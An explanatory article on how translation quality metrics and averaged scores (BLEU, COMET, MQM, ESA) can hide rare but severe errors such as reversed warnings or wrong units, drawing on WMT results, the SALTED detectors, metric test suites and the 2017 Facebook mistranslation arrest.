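# Why average quality scores can hide rare but severe errors in model outputs

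## How translations are scored, and what counts as a severe error

Researchers and companies compare machine translation programs by quality scores, which are nearly always averages. People or other programs rate hundreds of translated passages, and the mean of those ratings becomes the system's score. That mean can stay high even if the system occasionally produces a dangerous error, such as a safety warning with its meaning reversed. Other kinds of model output have the same problem, but researchers have measured it longest in translation, so the terms and most of the evidence come from that field.

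### From one sentence to one number

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. A system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian", as "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is flawless, but the translation changes "we" to "I" and Italian to Spanish. In this illustration, a scoring program rates the translation at 25%. This rating is a segment score. A segment is the unit of text that one rating covers, usually a sentence or a paragraph.

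Evaluators score every segment in a test set this way and take the mean. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs the best-known comparison of this kind. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers computed the results. A system's automatic score was the average of its paragraph scores, and its human score was the average of its human ratings. For English to Italian, each system received about 430 human ratings, and the top four systems averaged 79.4, 79.4, 79.0 and 78.7, too close for the organisers to separate statistically. A reader could not tell from these means whether one segment had scored 25.

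Overall scores affect which translation systems people evaluate and which models companies release. In 2025 WMT had more entries than people could rate, so the organisers ranked all of them with a blend of automatic scores and passed roughly 18 per language pair to human raters. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) collected 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems and observed that automatic scores are often the only tool used to decide which of two systems is better. They concluded that relying on one such score, BLEU, had led to bad deployment decisions.

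Developers also use scores to train models. Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry in the 2025 comparison, used two automatic scoring methods as its training signal. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters ranked it lower for many of those pairs, including English to Japanese, where it placed between eighth and twelfth. The WMT25 organisers suspect that training on automatic scores explains the gap.

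Human ratings are the more trusted evidence, but they are averaged too. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) propose spending most of a rating budget on the strongest systems to find the best one more cheaply. The "true" ranking they try to recover orders systems by their average score over all the test items, so in this field a "better" system is one with a higher average.

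### What goes into a score, and what comes out

A metric is a program that scores translations. Some metrics need a reference, which is a human translation of the same source text. The table lists the metrics and human rating schemes most relevant to what follows.

| Method | Who or what scores | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | a program | the translation and a reference | a number for how far the two share the same short word sequences |
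| COMET | a neural network that learned from human ratings | the source, the translation and a reference | one quality score |
| Quality estimation | a program | the source and the translation, without a reference | one quality score |
| Direct assessment | a person | the source and the translation | a rating from 0 to 100 |
| MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) | a professional translator | the source and the translation | a list of errors, each with a type and a severity, and a weighted count of them |
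| ESA (Error Span Annotation) | a trained annotator or translator | the source and the translation | a list of errors, each minor or major, and then a rating from 0 to 100 |

In MQM, as Lavie and colleagues describe it, a rater generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The full MQM framework also has a "critical" level above "major", but WMT's raters in 2025 used only minor and major. A translation could therefore lose five points for a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet, the same as for a badly garbled film title. Under ESA, the rater can give the leaflet a much lower final rating, but has to think of doing so.

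The rating scales describe in words what the scores mean. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of ESA in which the rater works on several translations of the same text side by side, and WMT (2026) planned contrastive ratings for its latest comparison. The lowest band of this scale, 0 to 20, is for a "violation of meaning", with large portions mistranslated, missing or incoherent. If a fluent hundred-word translation omits one "not", it violates the meaning even though no large portion is wrong, so a rater could defend quite different scores.

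### Critical errors

Here, "severe error" means any error that could cause real harm or seriously mislead a reader. WMT has a narrower term, "critical error", which its organisers introduced for a task in 2021. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a departure from the meaning of the source that misleads and may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial consequences.

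Such a departure can arise in three ways. In a mistranslation, the system changes the meaning of critical content, turns it into gibberish or leaves it in the source language. For example, "This is unbelievable" becomes "This is believable". In a hallucination, the system adds content that has no basis in the source, as when "They are the worst band!" becomes "Cold Play are the worst band!" In a deletion, the system omits critical content, such as the negation in "Don't buy this product!", which becomes "Do buy this product!"

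These examples come from the instructions for the annotators, which Specia, in *Critical error categories and examples*, published with the translations turned back into English. The instructions sort critical errors into five categories by subject:

| Category | Source | Translation, turned back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (hate, violence or profanity) | "you're hurting the planet" | "may the planet kill you" |
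| Health or safety | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" | "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" |
| Named entities | "LG releases new smartphone" | "Samsung releases new smartphone" |
| Sentiment or negation | "I would strongly recommend throwing this product in your garbage" | "I would strongly recommend throwing this product in your basket" |
| Numbers, times and units | "The meeting is at 8am" | "The meeting is at 8pm" |

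Translations are always judged against the source. If the source is abusive and the translation is equally abusive, there is no error. Faithfully translating reckless travel advice is not an error either, nor is converting 0 degrees Celsius to 32 degrees Fahrenheit. The definition of a severe error also excludes clumsy style and mistakes in spelling or grammar, such as the harmless one in "Read these instructions careful".

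The categories are a rough proxy for harm. Swapping LG for Samsung might move a share price or might not matter to anyone, and Specia's instructions count even a username split in two ("darthveder" becomes "darth father") as a critical error. The categories can also miss harmful errors, because Specia, Blain and colleagues told annotators to ignore critical errors outside the five categories. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) later added two: instructions that no longer lead to the intended result, and a catch-all category for other critical changes of meaning.

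In the 2021 task, three professional translators labelled each sentence and the majority decided, but agreement among them was low. Al Sharou and Specia ran a smaller test with 100 English sentences translated into Chinese, Italian and Arabic, using three annotators per language. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a sentence contained a critical error, the average kappa was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. On the type of error, it fell to 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42. These figures probably overstate agreement, because the researchers picked the sentences by hand and suspected that two of the Chinese annotators had worked together. Still, deciding whether a translation contains a critical error seems easier than classifying the error, and for most purposes it is also more useful.

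### A mistranslated greeting

The best-known case of harm from a critical error occurred in October 2017, when a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook beside a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. He wrote "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that the police connected the caption with the bulldozer, a type of vehicle that attackers had used before, and arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. No officer who knew Arabic had read the post. The police discovered the mistake while questioning him and released him.

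The cause inside the program is less clear. Magid writes that a single letter separates the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" from "hurt them", while Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* calls the original newspaper's description of the mistake puzzling. Whatever the cause, the error was a mistranslation in WMT's toxicity category, since the system introduced violence that was not in the source. The harm fell on the writer of the post, whereas the health and safety category covers only risks to the reader.

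### Severity, rarity and visibility

This error was severe and presumably rare, and the people who acted on it could not see it. These three properties are easy to confuse, but none follows from the others.

The severity of a translation error depends on its consequences, which vary with who uses the translation and for what. A friend of the worker who read "attack them" under a picture of a man with a coffee would probably have laughed. Police officers were using the translation to look for threats, so they detained him for a while. Test sets usually don't specify how a translation will be used, so raters have to imagine the consequences or rely on categories such as WMT's.

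How rare critical errors are depends on the system and on the texts it translates. Specia, Blain and colleagues call them rare, "as expected", but in their own training data the share of sentences with a critical error ranged from 9% for English to Japanese to 28% for English to German. The sentences came from Wikipedia comments, partly from a collection made for research on toxic language, and such text is full of insults and names. Al Sharou and Specia looked at the same data and concluded that critical errors are not rare. The two views are compatible because critical errors can affect 28% of sentences in one kind of text and a tiny share in another.

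Even a very low error rate can produce many errors when the volume is large. Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"* reports that Facebook was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day at the time. At a hypothetical rate of one post in a million, 4,500 posts a day would have contained a critical error. A test set of a few hundred segments would most likely have contained none.

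Someone who cannot read the source will notice an error only if the translation itself looks odd. In the 2025 comparison, several systems copied stretches of the English source into their output or wrote in the wrong language, and a reader who expected Marathi and got Hindi would know that something had gone wrong. "The meeting is at 8pm" and "attack them" give no such warning. Al Sharou and Specia point out that people who rely on machine translation usually lack the language skills to catch its errors. A professional rater who can see both texts is much better placed to catch them, but will not be there when the system is in use.

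Many errors combine these properties differently. "The man was seeing the his wife" contains an error that is obvious to anyone and harmless. In the 2025 results for Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety that the task required. Presumably for this reason, human raters gave several systems averages below 4 out of 100, including 3.2 for Shy-hunyuan-MT. The fault was common and hard for a qualified rater to miss, and the averages fully reflected it. Yet most Egyptians who can read can read Modern Standard Arabic, so such a translation may well be less dangerous than one from a system that averages 90 but reverses a warning once in ten thousand segments.

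Translations can therefore be safe despite a low average score, or dangerous despite a high one. Averages can still provide some evidence about severe errors, since a system that mangles every second sentence will mangle warnings too. Whether an average is informative about severe errors depends on how often they occur, how many points are deducted for each one, whether the metric or the rater detects them, and how many outputs the evaluators have tested.

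## What averaging does to a rare severe error

*SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022), a Microsoft study, compared three English-to-German translation systems on both their scores and a direct count of errors that can mislead a reader. One system scored clearly higher than another but made about twice as many of these errors.

Errors such as a wrong unit or a missing clause might appear only once in a million sentences, but a standard test set has only a few thousand. The researchers therefore translated large amounts of ordinary news text and searched the translations for these errors with small programs they called detectors. Each detector checks for one kind of error, using only the source sentence and its translation.

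### Detectors with almost no false alarms

For example, the detector for physical units checks that a translation keeps the unit of the source, so "10 feet" must not become "10 metres". The researchers wrote a table of acceptable German words for each English unit. If the source contains "feet" and the translation contains none of the German words listed for it, the detector flags the pair.

When people checked 100 flags from the detector's first version, 72 were real errors. The false alarms came from expressions like "missed by a mile" or "a few yards further", which a good German translation can render without miles or yards. The researchers then limited the detector to units that follow a number, and 94 of the next 100 flags were real errors. The other six came from gaps in the table, which didn't list "Morgen" as a translation of "acres". After the researchers filled the gaps, all 100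 flags in the third check were real errors.

They built six more detectors in the same way, for currencies, words like "million", web addresses, numbers written in digits (24.70 turning into 2,470), dropped content and hallucinations. They then tested all seven on 250,000 new sentences translated by a different system. Six detectors raised no false alarms. The digit detector raised 5 among its 67 flags, on oddities such as "1.1/2 hours". Some of the perfect records are weak evidence, because the hallucination detector had raised only one flag and the currency detector four.

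The same three researchers acknowledge in *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (2022) that detectors strict enough to be this precise miss many errors. The counts are therefore best read as minimums. For example, in a sentence of fewer than 50 words, the detector for dropped content reacts only when more than ten content words have no counterpart in the translation, so it would miss a dropped "not". The hallucination detector catches runaway repetition and cases where five or more different sentences receive the same translation. One commercial system, for instance, turned "The Cougars are supposed to play No." and several other fragments into the German headings for "web links" and "references".

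A flagged translation is not always harmful. The rule for units also forbids turning "10 miles" into "16 km", because the researchers did not trust translation models to do arithmetic. That translation would usually serve a reader well.

### Higher scores, more errors

The researchers trained three systems on data from WMT's 2020 competition. The first learned from all 48.2 million sentence pairs, including the bad ones. The second learned from the pairs left after a standard filter removed those that were very long, in the wrong language or very unequal in length. The third learned from pairs filtered with the detectors. The researchers computed BLEU and COMET scores on the usual WMT test set, and counted errors in the translations of a million other news sentences.

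| | No filter | Standard filter | Detectors as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| COMET | 42.05 | 38.12 | 45.79 |
| Dropped content | 742 | 309 | 365 |
| Hallucinations | 37 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong numbers (digits) | 1,000 | 503 | 429 |
| Wrong large-number words | 113 | 60 | 67 |
| Wrong physical units | 141 | 151 | 126 |
| Wrong currencies | 17 | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong web terms | 43 | 39 | 33 |
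| All flags | 2,093 | 1,069 | 1,041 |

A developer who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the standard filter had made the system worse and would release the unfiltered system, even though it dropped content more than twice as often as the filtered one and got twice as many numbers wrong.

The comparison cannot show that the faulty sentences themselves scored well, because the scores and the error counts come from different texts. Unit errors did not follow the pattern, as the unfiltered system made slightly fewer of them. The third system had the best scores and made about as few errors as the second. A system can therefore have both good averages and few severe errors, but good averages alone do not establish that severe errors are few.

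Raunak and colleagues also ran the detectors on the January 2021 versions of commercial systems. In 100,000 sentences, the detectors raised 318 flags for Google's system, 54 for Amazon's and 25 for Microsoft's. The researchers worked for Microsoft, but they applied the same rules to every system. In one example, an instruction for pupils to "stay 6 feet apart" was translated into German as 6 metres. The winner of WMT's 2021 news competition received 1,226 flags in a million sentences, about as many as the two filtered systems.

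### Errors that the scoring program did not mark down

Faulty translations pull an average down only if they receive low scores. The researchers tested whether they do by using a quality-estimation version of COMET to rank all million translations by the unfiltered system. Of 100 confirmed unit errors in its output, none was among the 10,000 lowest-scored translations, and only 3 were among the lowest 100,000, where 10 would be expected by chance. Rereading the lowest-scored tenth would therefore have found fewer unit errors than rereading a random tenth.

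The scores were somewhat informative, since about 52% of all translations scored below 0.3 and 70 of the 100 errors were among them. Most of the errors seem to have ranked in the middle, presumably because only the unit was wrong. In one case the program scored an error higher than its correction, giving 8.73 to a translation that told children to keep six metres apart and 6.00 to a corrected version with six feet.

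To reduce the unit errors, the researchers next took correct sentence pairs that contained a unit and replaced it with a different one in both languages, so that "43 mm" became "43 feet" in the English and "43 Fuß" in the German. They then trained the second system further on a mix of ordinary pairs and 10,000 to 50,000 of these new ones. In 100,000 news sentences, the number of flagged unit errors fell from 19 to between 2 and 4. BLEU went from 31.4 to between 31.4 and 31.6, so a team that tracked only BLEU would have seen no reason to make the repair.

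Swapping units in this way also produced new test sentences, and the detector flagged 4,503 errors in about 204,000 of them, or 2.2%. The rate in ordinary news was more than a hundred times lower, partly because most news sentences contain no units. The errors were rare largely because the news contained few sentences of the kind that trigger them, and a parts catalogue would contain many more.

These systems are now old, and their exact error counts are of historical interest. Large language models also made number errors, at least at first. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found error rates of up to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on numbers with units such as "million" and "billion". They built their Chinese and English test from real business data. Rules like those in SALTED are less outdated than the systems.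 *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which describes a program for checking farm machinery manuals, still credits rule-based detectors with high precision on numbers and units.

### The arithmetic of the mean

If a share *p* of a system's outputs have severe errors, and each of those outputs loses *d* points, the mean score falls by *p* × *d*. For example, if one output in 1,000 loses 80 points, the mean falls by 0.001 × 80 = 0.08 points.

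If the developers also polish the system's style so that each of the other 999 outputs gains 0.1 points, this adds 0.0999 points to the mean. The new system then scores 0.02 points higher than its predecessor, although it makes one severe error per thousand outputs and its predecessor made none. The severe errors lower the mean by only about 0.08 points, which is about a ninth of the 0.7 points separating WMT's four statistically tied English-to-Italian systems in 2025.

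Making the error more terrible hardly changes the sum. On a scale from 0 to 100 no output can lose more than 100 points, so an error in one output per 1,000 can never cost more than 0.1. This also explains how the SALTED scores could point the wrong way. The unfiltered system drew 1,024 more flags per million sentences than the one with the standard filter. Even if every flagged translation had lost 100 COMET points, the mean would have dropped by about 0.1, while the actual gap was 3.93 points in the unfiltered system's favour. (BLEU pools its word counts over the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores, so the formula fits it only loosely.)

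The formula also shows how much a high mean can guarantee. If the mean is 95, the outputs have lost 5 points on average, so at most 5/80 of them, or 6.25%, can have lost 80 points or more. This guarantee is weak, and it limits severe errors only if the scorer deducts at least 80 points for them. Guaranteeing at most one such error per 1,000 outputs would require a mean of at least 99.92.

Two systems can also have the same mean but very different worst cases. Imagine that both translate 1,000 sentences from medicine leaflets. System A scores 90 on every sentence. System B reverses a warning in one sentence and scores 10 on it, but scores 90.08 on each of the other 999. Both means are 90. The median would be even more misleading, because System B's is higher.

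Reporting the spread of the scores is of limited help. In this artificial example it would distinguish B from A, because A's scores do not vary at all, but real segment scores vary a great deal. If their standard deviation is 15, adding an 80-point loss in one output per 1,000 raises it to about 15.2, an increase too small to attract attention.

### Severity weights and what they trade

MQM seems better suited to the problem because it can weight severe errors more heavily than slight ones, but it still averages the points. A common set of weights is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. With these weights, one critical error per 1,000 segments adds 25 points, the same as one minor error in every 40 segments. A developer can therefore offset a reversed warning in every 1,000 segments by fixing a clumsy preposition in every 40.

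The following three imaginary systems have each translated 1,000 segments:

| System | Minor errors | Major errors | Critical errors | Total points | Mean penalty per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| B | 500 | 80 | 4 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Real totals can conceal similar differences. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial speech-translation systems with 26 human interpreters, counting five minor errors as one major error. On part of an unscripted interview, the three best systems averaged 15.0 by this count, and the four human performances closest to them averaged 14.6. The systems averaged 11.0 major errors of meaning or logic, compared with 5.75 for the human performances. They averaged only 0.33 major omissions, compared with 5.5 for the human performances. Both kinds of error can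 be dangerous, but a hospital or a court would want to know which to expect, because omissions leave listeners without information while distortions give them false information.

The weights have little to do with harm. WMT's 5-to-1 ratio comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a large study at Google. The researchers fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and resampled their data to see how much the ranking of systems changed. A major weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. The researchers left out the critical level because its definition often depends on context and they expected raters to disagree about it.

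They did reserve a penalty of 25 points for one case, a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors. So a fluent sentence with a reversed warning gets a penalty of 5 points and complete gibberish gets 25, even though a reader of gibberish knows not to rely on it. In their English-to-German results, the best machine system had a mean penalty of 2.02 points per segment and the next best 2.25. One extra reversed warning per 1,000 segments would have added 0.005 points to a system's mean penalty, 1/46 of the gap between the two systems.

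Other papers have made different choices. For translated memes, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) also merges critical errors into major ones because the distinction meant little in such material, which seems reasonable. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), on translation from classical languages, calls 25, 5 and 1 the "standard weights". For emotional posts on Chinese social media, Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, set the critical weight at 10 because it gave more stable rankings than 15 or 25. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation they used to measure stability was only 0.27 for a weight of 10 and about 0.05 for the alternatives. It is also, again, evidence about stability, and doesn't measure how bad a critical error is.

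Even an agreed weight does not settle what an error costs, because that depends on the formula around it. In *MITRA-Swarm*, a translation starts at 100 and loses 25 points for a critical error, whatever its length. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, a study of Arabic dialects, divide the penalty by the number of words:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / words), but never below 0

Under this formula, a critical error reduces the score of any sentence of 25 words or fewer to 0. In a 200-word passage, the same error lowers the score by 12.5 points. Dividing by length makes sense if the score is supposed to show how much editing a text needs, but correct words elsewhere in the passage don't reduce the harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose.

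In a scorecard from *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026), a machine-translated abstract of a scientific paper, 147 words long in the original, had 16 minor and 5 major errors. These added up to 41 penalty points, for a score of 72.1. The translation would have scored higher, at 83.0, if its only error had been a critical one, which the researchers define as an error that makes the content completely false or unusable.

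Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had specialists rate 60 translations of passages by Galen, an ancient Greek physician. The translations came from 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The scoring weighted errors 1, 5 or 25 by severity, divided the total penalty by length and set a pass mark of 87. Nine translations passed even though each contained at least one critical error.

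In that study, translations of Galen's treatise on the mixtures of the body averaged 95.2, and translations of his book of drug recipes averaged 79.9. Three passages from the recipe book accounted for most of the difference, and without them its mean was 93.1. But the remaining 21 translations from the recipe book still contained 8 critical errors, against 5 in the 30 from the treatise, more than twice as many per translation. Zainaldin and colleagues describe this as similar average quality with lower reliability.

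Many formulas also limit how much one segment can lose. Magdy and colleagues set the minimum score at 0. *MQM-APE* (2024) caps the penalty at 25 points, so a second critical error in the same segment adds nothing. Freitag and colleagues told raters to mark no more than five errors per segment. These limits keep one disastrous segment from dominating the results, which is sensible when the results are meant to describe typical quality. But severe errors do cluster. One model made 13 critical errors in a single passage of Galen, and in Minder and colleagues' study, all the critical errors that remained after human correction were in one text.

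### Could the mean be the right summary after all?

A defender of averages can reply that the problem in all these examples is the scoring and not the mean. If each output's score were the actual harm it does, the mean would be the expected harm per output, and multiplying it by the number of outputs would give the total harm. Two systems with equal means would do equal harm over the same number of outputs, and someone who wanted as little harm as possible would have no reason to prefer either.

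With suitable weights, the earlier paradox disappears. If the penalty is 1 point for a harmless slip and 10,000 for a reversed warning, one reversed warning per 1,000 segments adds 10 points per segment on average. That is as much as ten harmless slips in every segment, and stylistic polish won't make up for it.

Much of this objection is right, because rarity should count for something. If a system makes one severe error in ten billion outputs, it would be foolish to replace it with one that makes none but garbles every other sentence. A rule that rejects any system with a single critical error avoids the arithmetic above, but it treats one failure in a thousand the same as one in ten. The objection shows that trading severe errors against slight ones is not absurd in itself. The question is how many slight errors should count as much as one severe error.

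The usual weights do badly at comparing severe errors with minor ones. If a critical error has a weight of 25 and a minor error a weight of 1, a translation scores better with one more critical error and 26 fewer minor ones. That trade may be acceptable for memes, but it is hard to imagine anyone accepting it for medicine leaflets. A rating from 0 to 100 has a similar problem. If raters use whole numbers, a translation loses at least 1 point for any flaw they record and at most 100 points in total, so no error can count for more than 100 of the smallest flaws. Ding asked ten working interpreters how many minor errors would match one major error in their effect on communication, and the most common answer was five. But the survey was informal and covered ordinary major errors, not ones that lead to injuries or arrests.

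The harm also depends on who is reading. Zainaldin and colleagues point out that a scholar who knows Greek can spot and correct an isolated critical error in an otherwise good translation, but the same error may make the whole passage untrustworthy for someone who cannot check the source. The error would need a small weight for the first reader and a large one for the second. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level for a similar reason. That was defensible for a general comparison of systems, but it means the resulting average cannot be used to estimate harm in any particular use.

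Annotators would also have to agree on severity, and they agree only moderately. When two annotators in Magdy and colleagues' study marked the same stretch of text, their agreement on its severity had a kappa of 0.427. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, a disagreement of one level changes the penalty for an error fivefold. With weights that reflected real differences in harm, it could change the penalty a hundredfold or more.

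Realistic weights would also make the averages much less stable. Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German test has 1,418 segments. If a system reverses a warning once in 1,000 segments on average, there is a 24% chance that the test contains no such error. If a reversed warning carries a penalty of 10,000 points, each one in the test adds about 7 points to the mean penalty per segment, which is more than three times the mean penalty of the best machine system in that study. The ranking would therefore mostly reflect luck. This is probably one reason people who choose weights for stable rankings end up with modest weights. A much larger test would help, but it would cost much more.

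Finally, a weight can only apply to an error that the scorer detects. In the SALTED example, the program scored the translation with "six metres" higher than the corrected one with "six feet", so the loss *d* for that error was negative.

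## Why a metric may barely react to a changed meaning

Errors like the "six metres" in the SALTED study are hidden even before scores are averaged, because the faulty segments themselves score too high. BLEU and COMET both tend to react weakly to small changes of meaning. BLEU does so because it counts words regardless of what they mean, and COMET because it learns to imitate human ratings, few of which concern severe errors.

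### BLEU treats all words alike

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how many word sequences a set of translations shares with the references:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the translations that also occur in the matching references, *p*₂ is the same share for sequences of two words, and so on up to sequences of four. The brevity penalty *B* is 1 if the translations are in total at least as long as the references, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* is the total length of the references and *c* is that of the translations.

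BLEU adds up the matches and the sequences across the whole test set, then divides the total matches by the total sequences. A bad sentence therefore has no score of its own that could stand out. It only adds slightly fewer matches to a very large total.

Suppose a system translates 1,000 sentences of 25 words each, *B* is 1, and the system gets a single word wrong. That word belongs to at most one sequence of one word, two sequences of two words, three of three and four of four, so the error can remove at most ten matches:

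| Length of sequence | Sequences in the test set | Matches without the error | Matches with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 25,000 | 16,000 | 15,999 |
| 2 words | 24,000 | 9,600 | 9,598 |
| 3 words | 23,000 | 6,000 | 5,997 |
| 4 words | 22,000 | 4,000 | 3,996 |

BLEU falls by about 0.015 points, from 33.195 to 33.180. Leaving out a "not" lowers the score by about the same amount, and so does replacing a word with a harmless synonym. *ACES*, a large collection of test cases for metrics by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, gives an example with the reference "I hated every bit of school!" One translation has "loathed" instead of "hated" and the other has "loved". Both share the same word sequences with the reference, so BLEU gives them the same score.

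The position of a wrong word affects the score more than its meaning does. The last word of a sentence belongs to only one sequence of each length, so getting it wrong lowers the score by about 0.005 points, a third as much as an error in the middle. If the system had already used a synonym that is not in the reference, replacing that synonym with its opposite does not change the score. The SALTED systems with no filter and with the standard filter were one BLEU point apart, a difference that would take almost 70 wrong words in this example.

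### COMET learns from ratings that rarely involve severe errors

COMET was meant to account for meaning, which BLEU does not. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a multilingual language model with an added part that outputs a score. The network turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, then combines these lists to compute one score. Its developers train it on translations that people rated in earlier WMT comparisons, adjusting the network to minimize the average squared difference between its scores and the human ratings.

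Because the network represents content and not only words, COMET can recognise "loathed" as a good substitute for "hated". But training only teaches it distinctions that bring its scores closer to the ratings, and rare errors contribute little to that. Suppose one training example in 10,000 has a reversed meaning, and the raters took off 80 points for it. A network that overlooks every one of these errors increases its average squared difference by 0.0001 × 80² = 0.64. In tests by Zouhar and colleagues, COMET's scores were on average 10 to 12 points away from the human ratings, which implies an average squared difference of about 100 or more. Learning to catch all the reversed meanings would therefore improve the result by less than 1%. If such errors made up one example in 100, the same oversight would add 64, and training would push hard against it. (All this assumes that the raters noticed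 the errors in the first place.)

Zouhar and colleagues also showed that COMET's scores depend on how many bad translations are in its training data. They removed the worst-rated quarter of the English-to-German training examples and retrained COMET. The average score of the same German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790, while the score for English to Chinese stayed at 0.770.

Some outputs are so unusual that a metric's training data probably contain no examples of them. On COMET's scale from 0 to 1, a set of completely empty German translations averaged 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a commercial system. For English to Chinese, 6 of that system's 2,075 real translations scored lower than an empty line would have. When researchers submitted Ukrainian translations for a task that required Russian, the average fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. These failures are easy to handle, and the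 researchers recommend setting the score to 0 for empty outputs and outputs in the wrong language. No such simple check will find a wrong digit in a fluent sentence.

### What happens when COMET chooses the translation

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for such weaknesses by using metrics to choose translations. For each sentence, they had a translation program generate 100 candidates. They then used a metric to compare each candidate with all the others, as if the others were references, and selected the candidate with the highest average score. If a metric hardly penalises wrong numbers, this method will select candidates with wrong numbers more often.

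They tried this on English and German news in both directions. When they used BLEU to choose the translations, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong. With chrF++, which is similar to BLEU but mainly counts matching sequences of characters, 4.6% were wrong. The share was 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on direct assessments and 16.6% with a version trained on MQM scores. One of the chosen translations had a musician leaving his band in 1980 instead of 1970. The MQM version's high error rate is surprising because MQM raters have to mark each error separately.

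In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail of a translation at a time and measured how far the COMET score dropped, using two human translations as references. For English to German, changing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.295 on average, about 15 times as much as changing one digit in a number, which lowered it by 0.019. Yet the wrong digit is harder for a reader to catch, because it looks like any other digit, while a misspelled noun is usually still recognizable.

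Such small drops are also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in wording. When the 100 candidates served as references, altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average. Replacing one correct human translation with another changed the score by an average of 0.111, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Training COMET on more of these errors helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich supplemented the 640,000 original examples with about 61,000 that had corrupted numbers or names and correspondingly lower ratings. Even the strictest version still reacted less to a changed digit than to a changed letter in a noun. The researchers suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, and that this is difficult to undo later.

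The experiment probably overstates how often such errors occur in practice. When the translation program chose its output in the usual way, without a metric, the numbers in its translations matched the source more often than with any of the four metrics. But the result suggests that a system trained with automatic scores, as Shy-hunyuan-MT was, may learn to make the errors that the scores don't penalise.

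### Noticing an error and penalising it

Researchers more often test a metric with minimal pairs, two translations that are identical except for one error. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) contains about 31,000 of these pairs, made from English translations of sentences in ten languages. It covers 35 kinds of error, from a missing full stop to a wrong number or a reversed negation, and measures how often each metric gives the better translation the higher score.

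When researchers altered translations to introduce errors that they classed as critical, BLEU scored the original above the altered version in 80% of pairs, COMET in 96%, and a quality-estimation version of COMET in 84%. Most of BLEU's failures were ties, because BLEU gives both versions the same score if the changed word was not in the reference translation anyway.

The 96% comes from the same MQM-trained version of COMET that chose so many translations with wrong numbers in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiments. The two results are compatible because the translations in a minimal pair differ only in the error, so even a tiny deduction ranks the correct one higher. Real translations differ in many ways at once, and a smoother phrase elsewhere can easily outweigh a small deduction for a wrong number.

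Karpinska and colleagues also measured the size of the deductions, as a share of what the metric deducts for an empty translation. BERTScore, which compares the words of the translation and the reference by the similarity of their vectors in a language model, deducted 4% for a wrong number and 33% for writing the whole sentence in lower case. The quality-estimation version of COMET deducted 16% for a reversed negation but at least 46% for a repeated word. These metrics lower the score for most severe errors, but *d* in the earlier formula is then very small, so the average would hardly move even if the errors were fairly common.

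ACES tests metrics on harder pairs of translations, and in many of them the better translation is worded differently from the reference. Its 36,476 examples cover 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. In one example, the reference lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album, and the wrong translation is identical except that "Garza" replaces Madonna. The correct translation is also worded much like the reference in an easier version of this test, but in the hardest version it reads "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though", which shares few word sequences with the reference.

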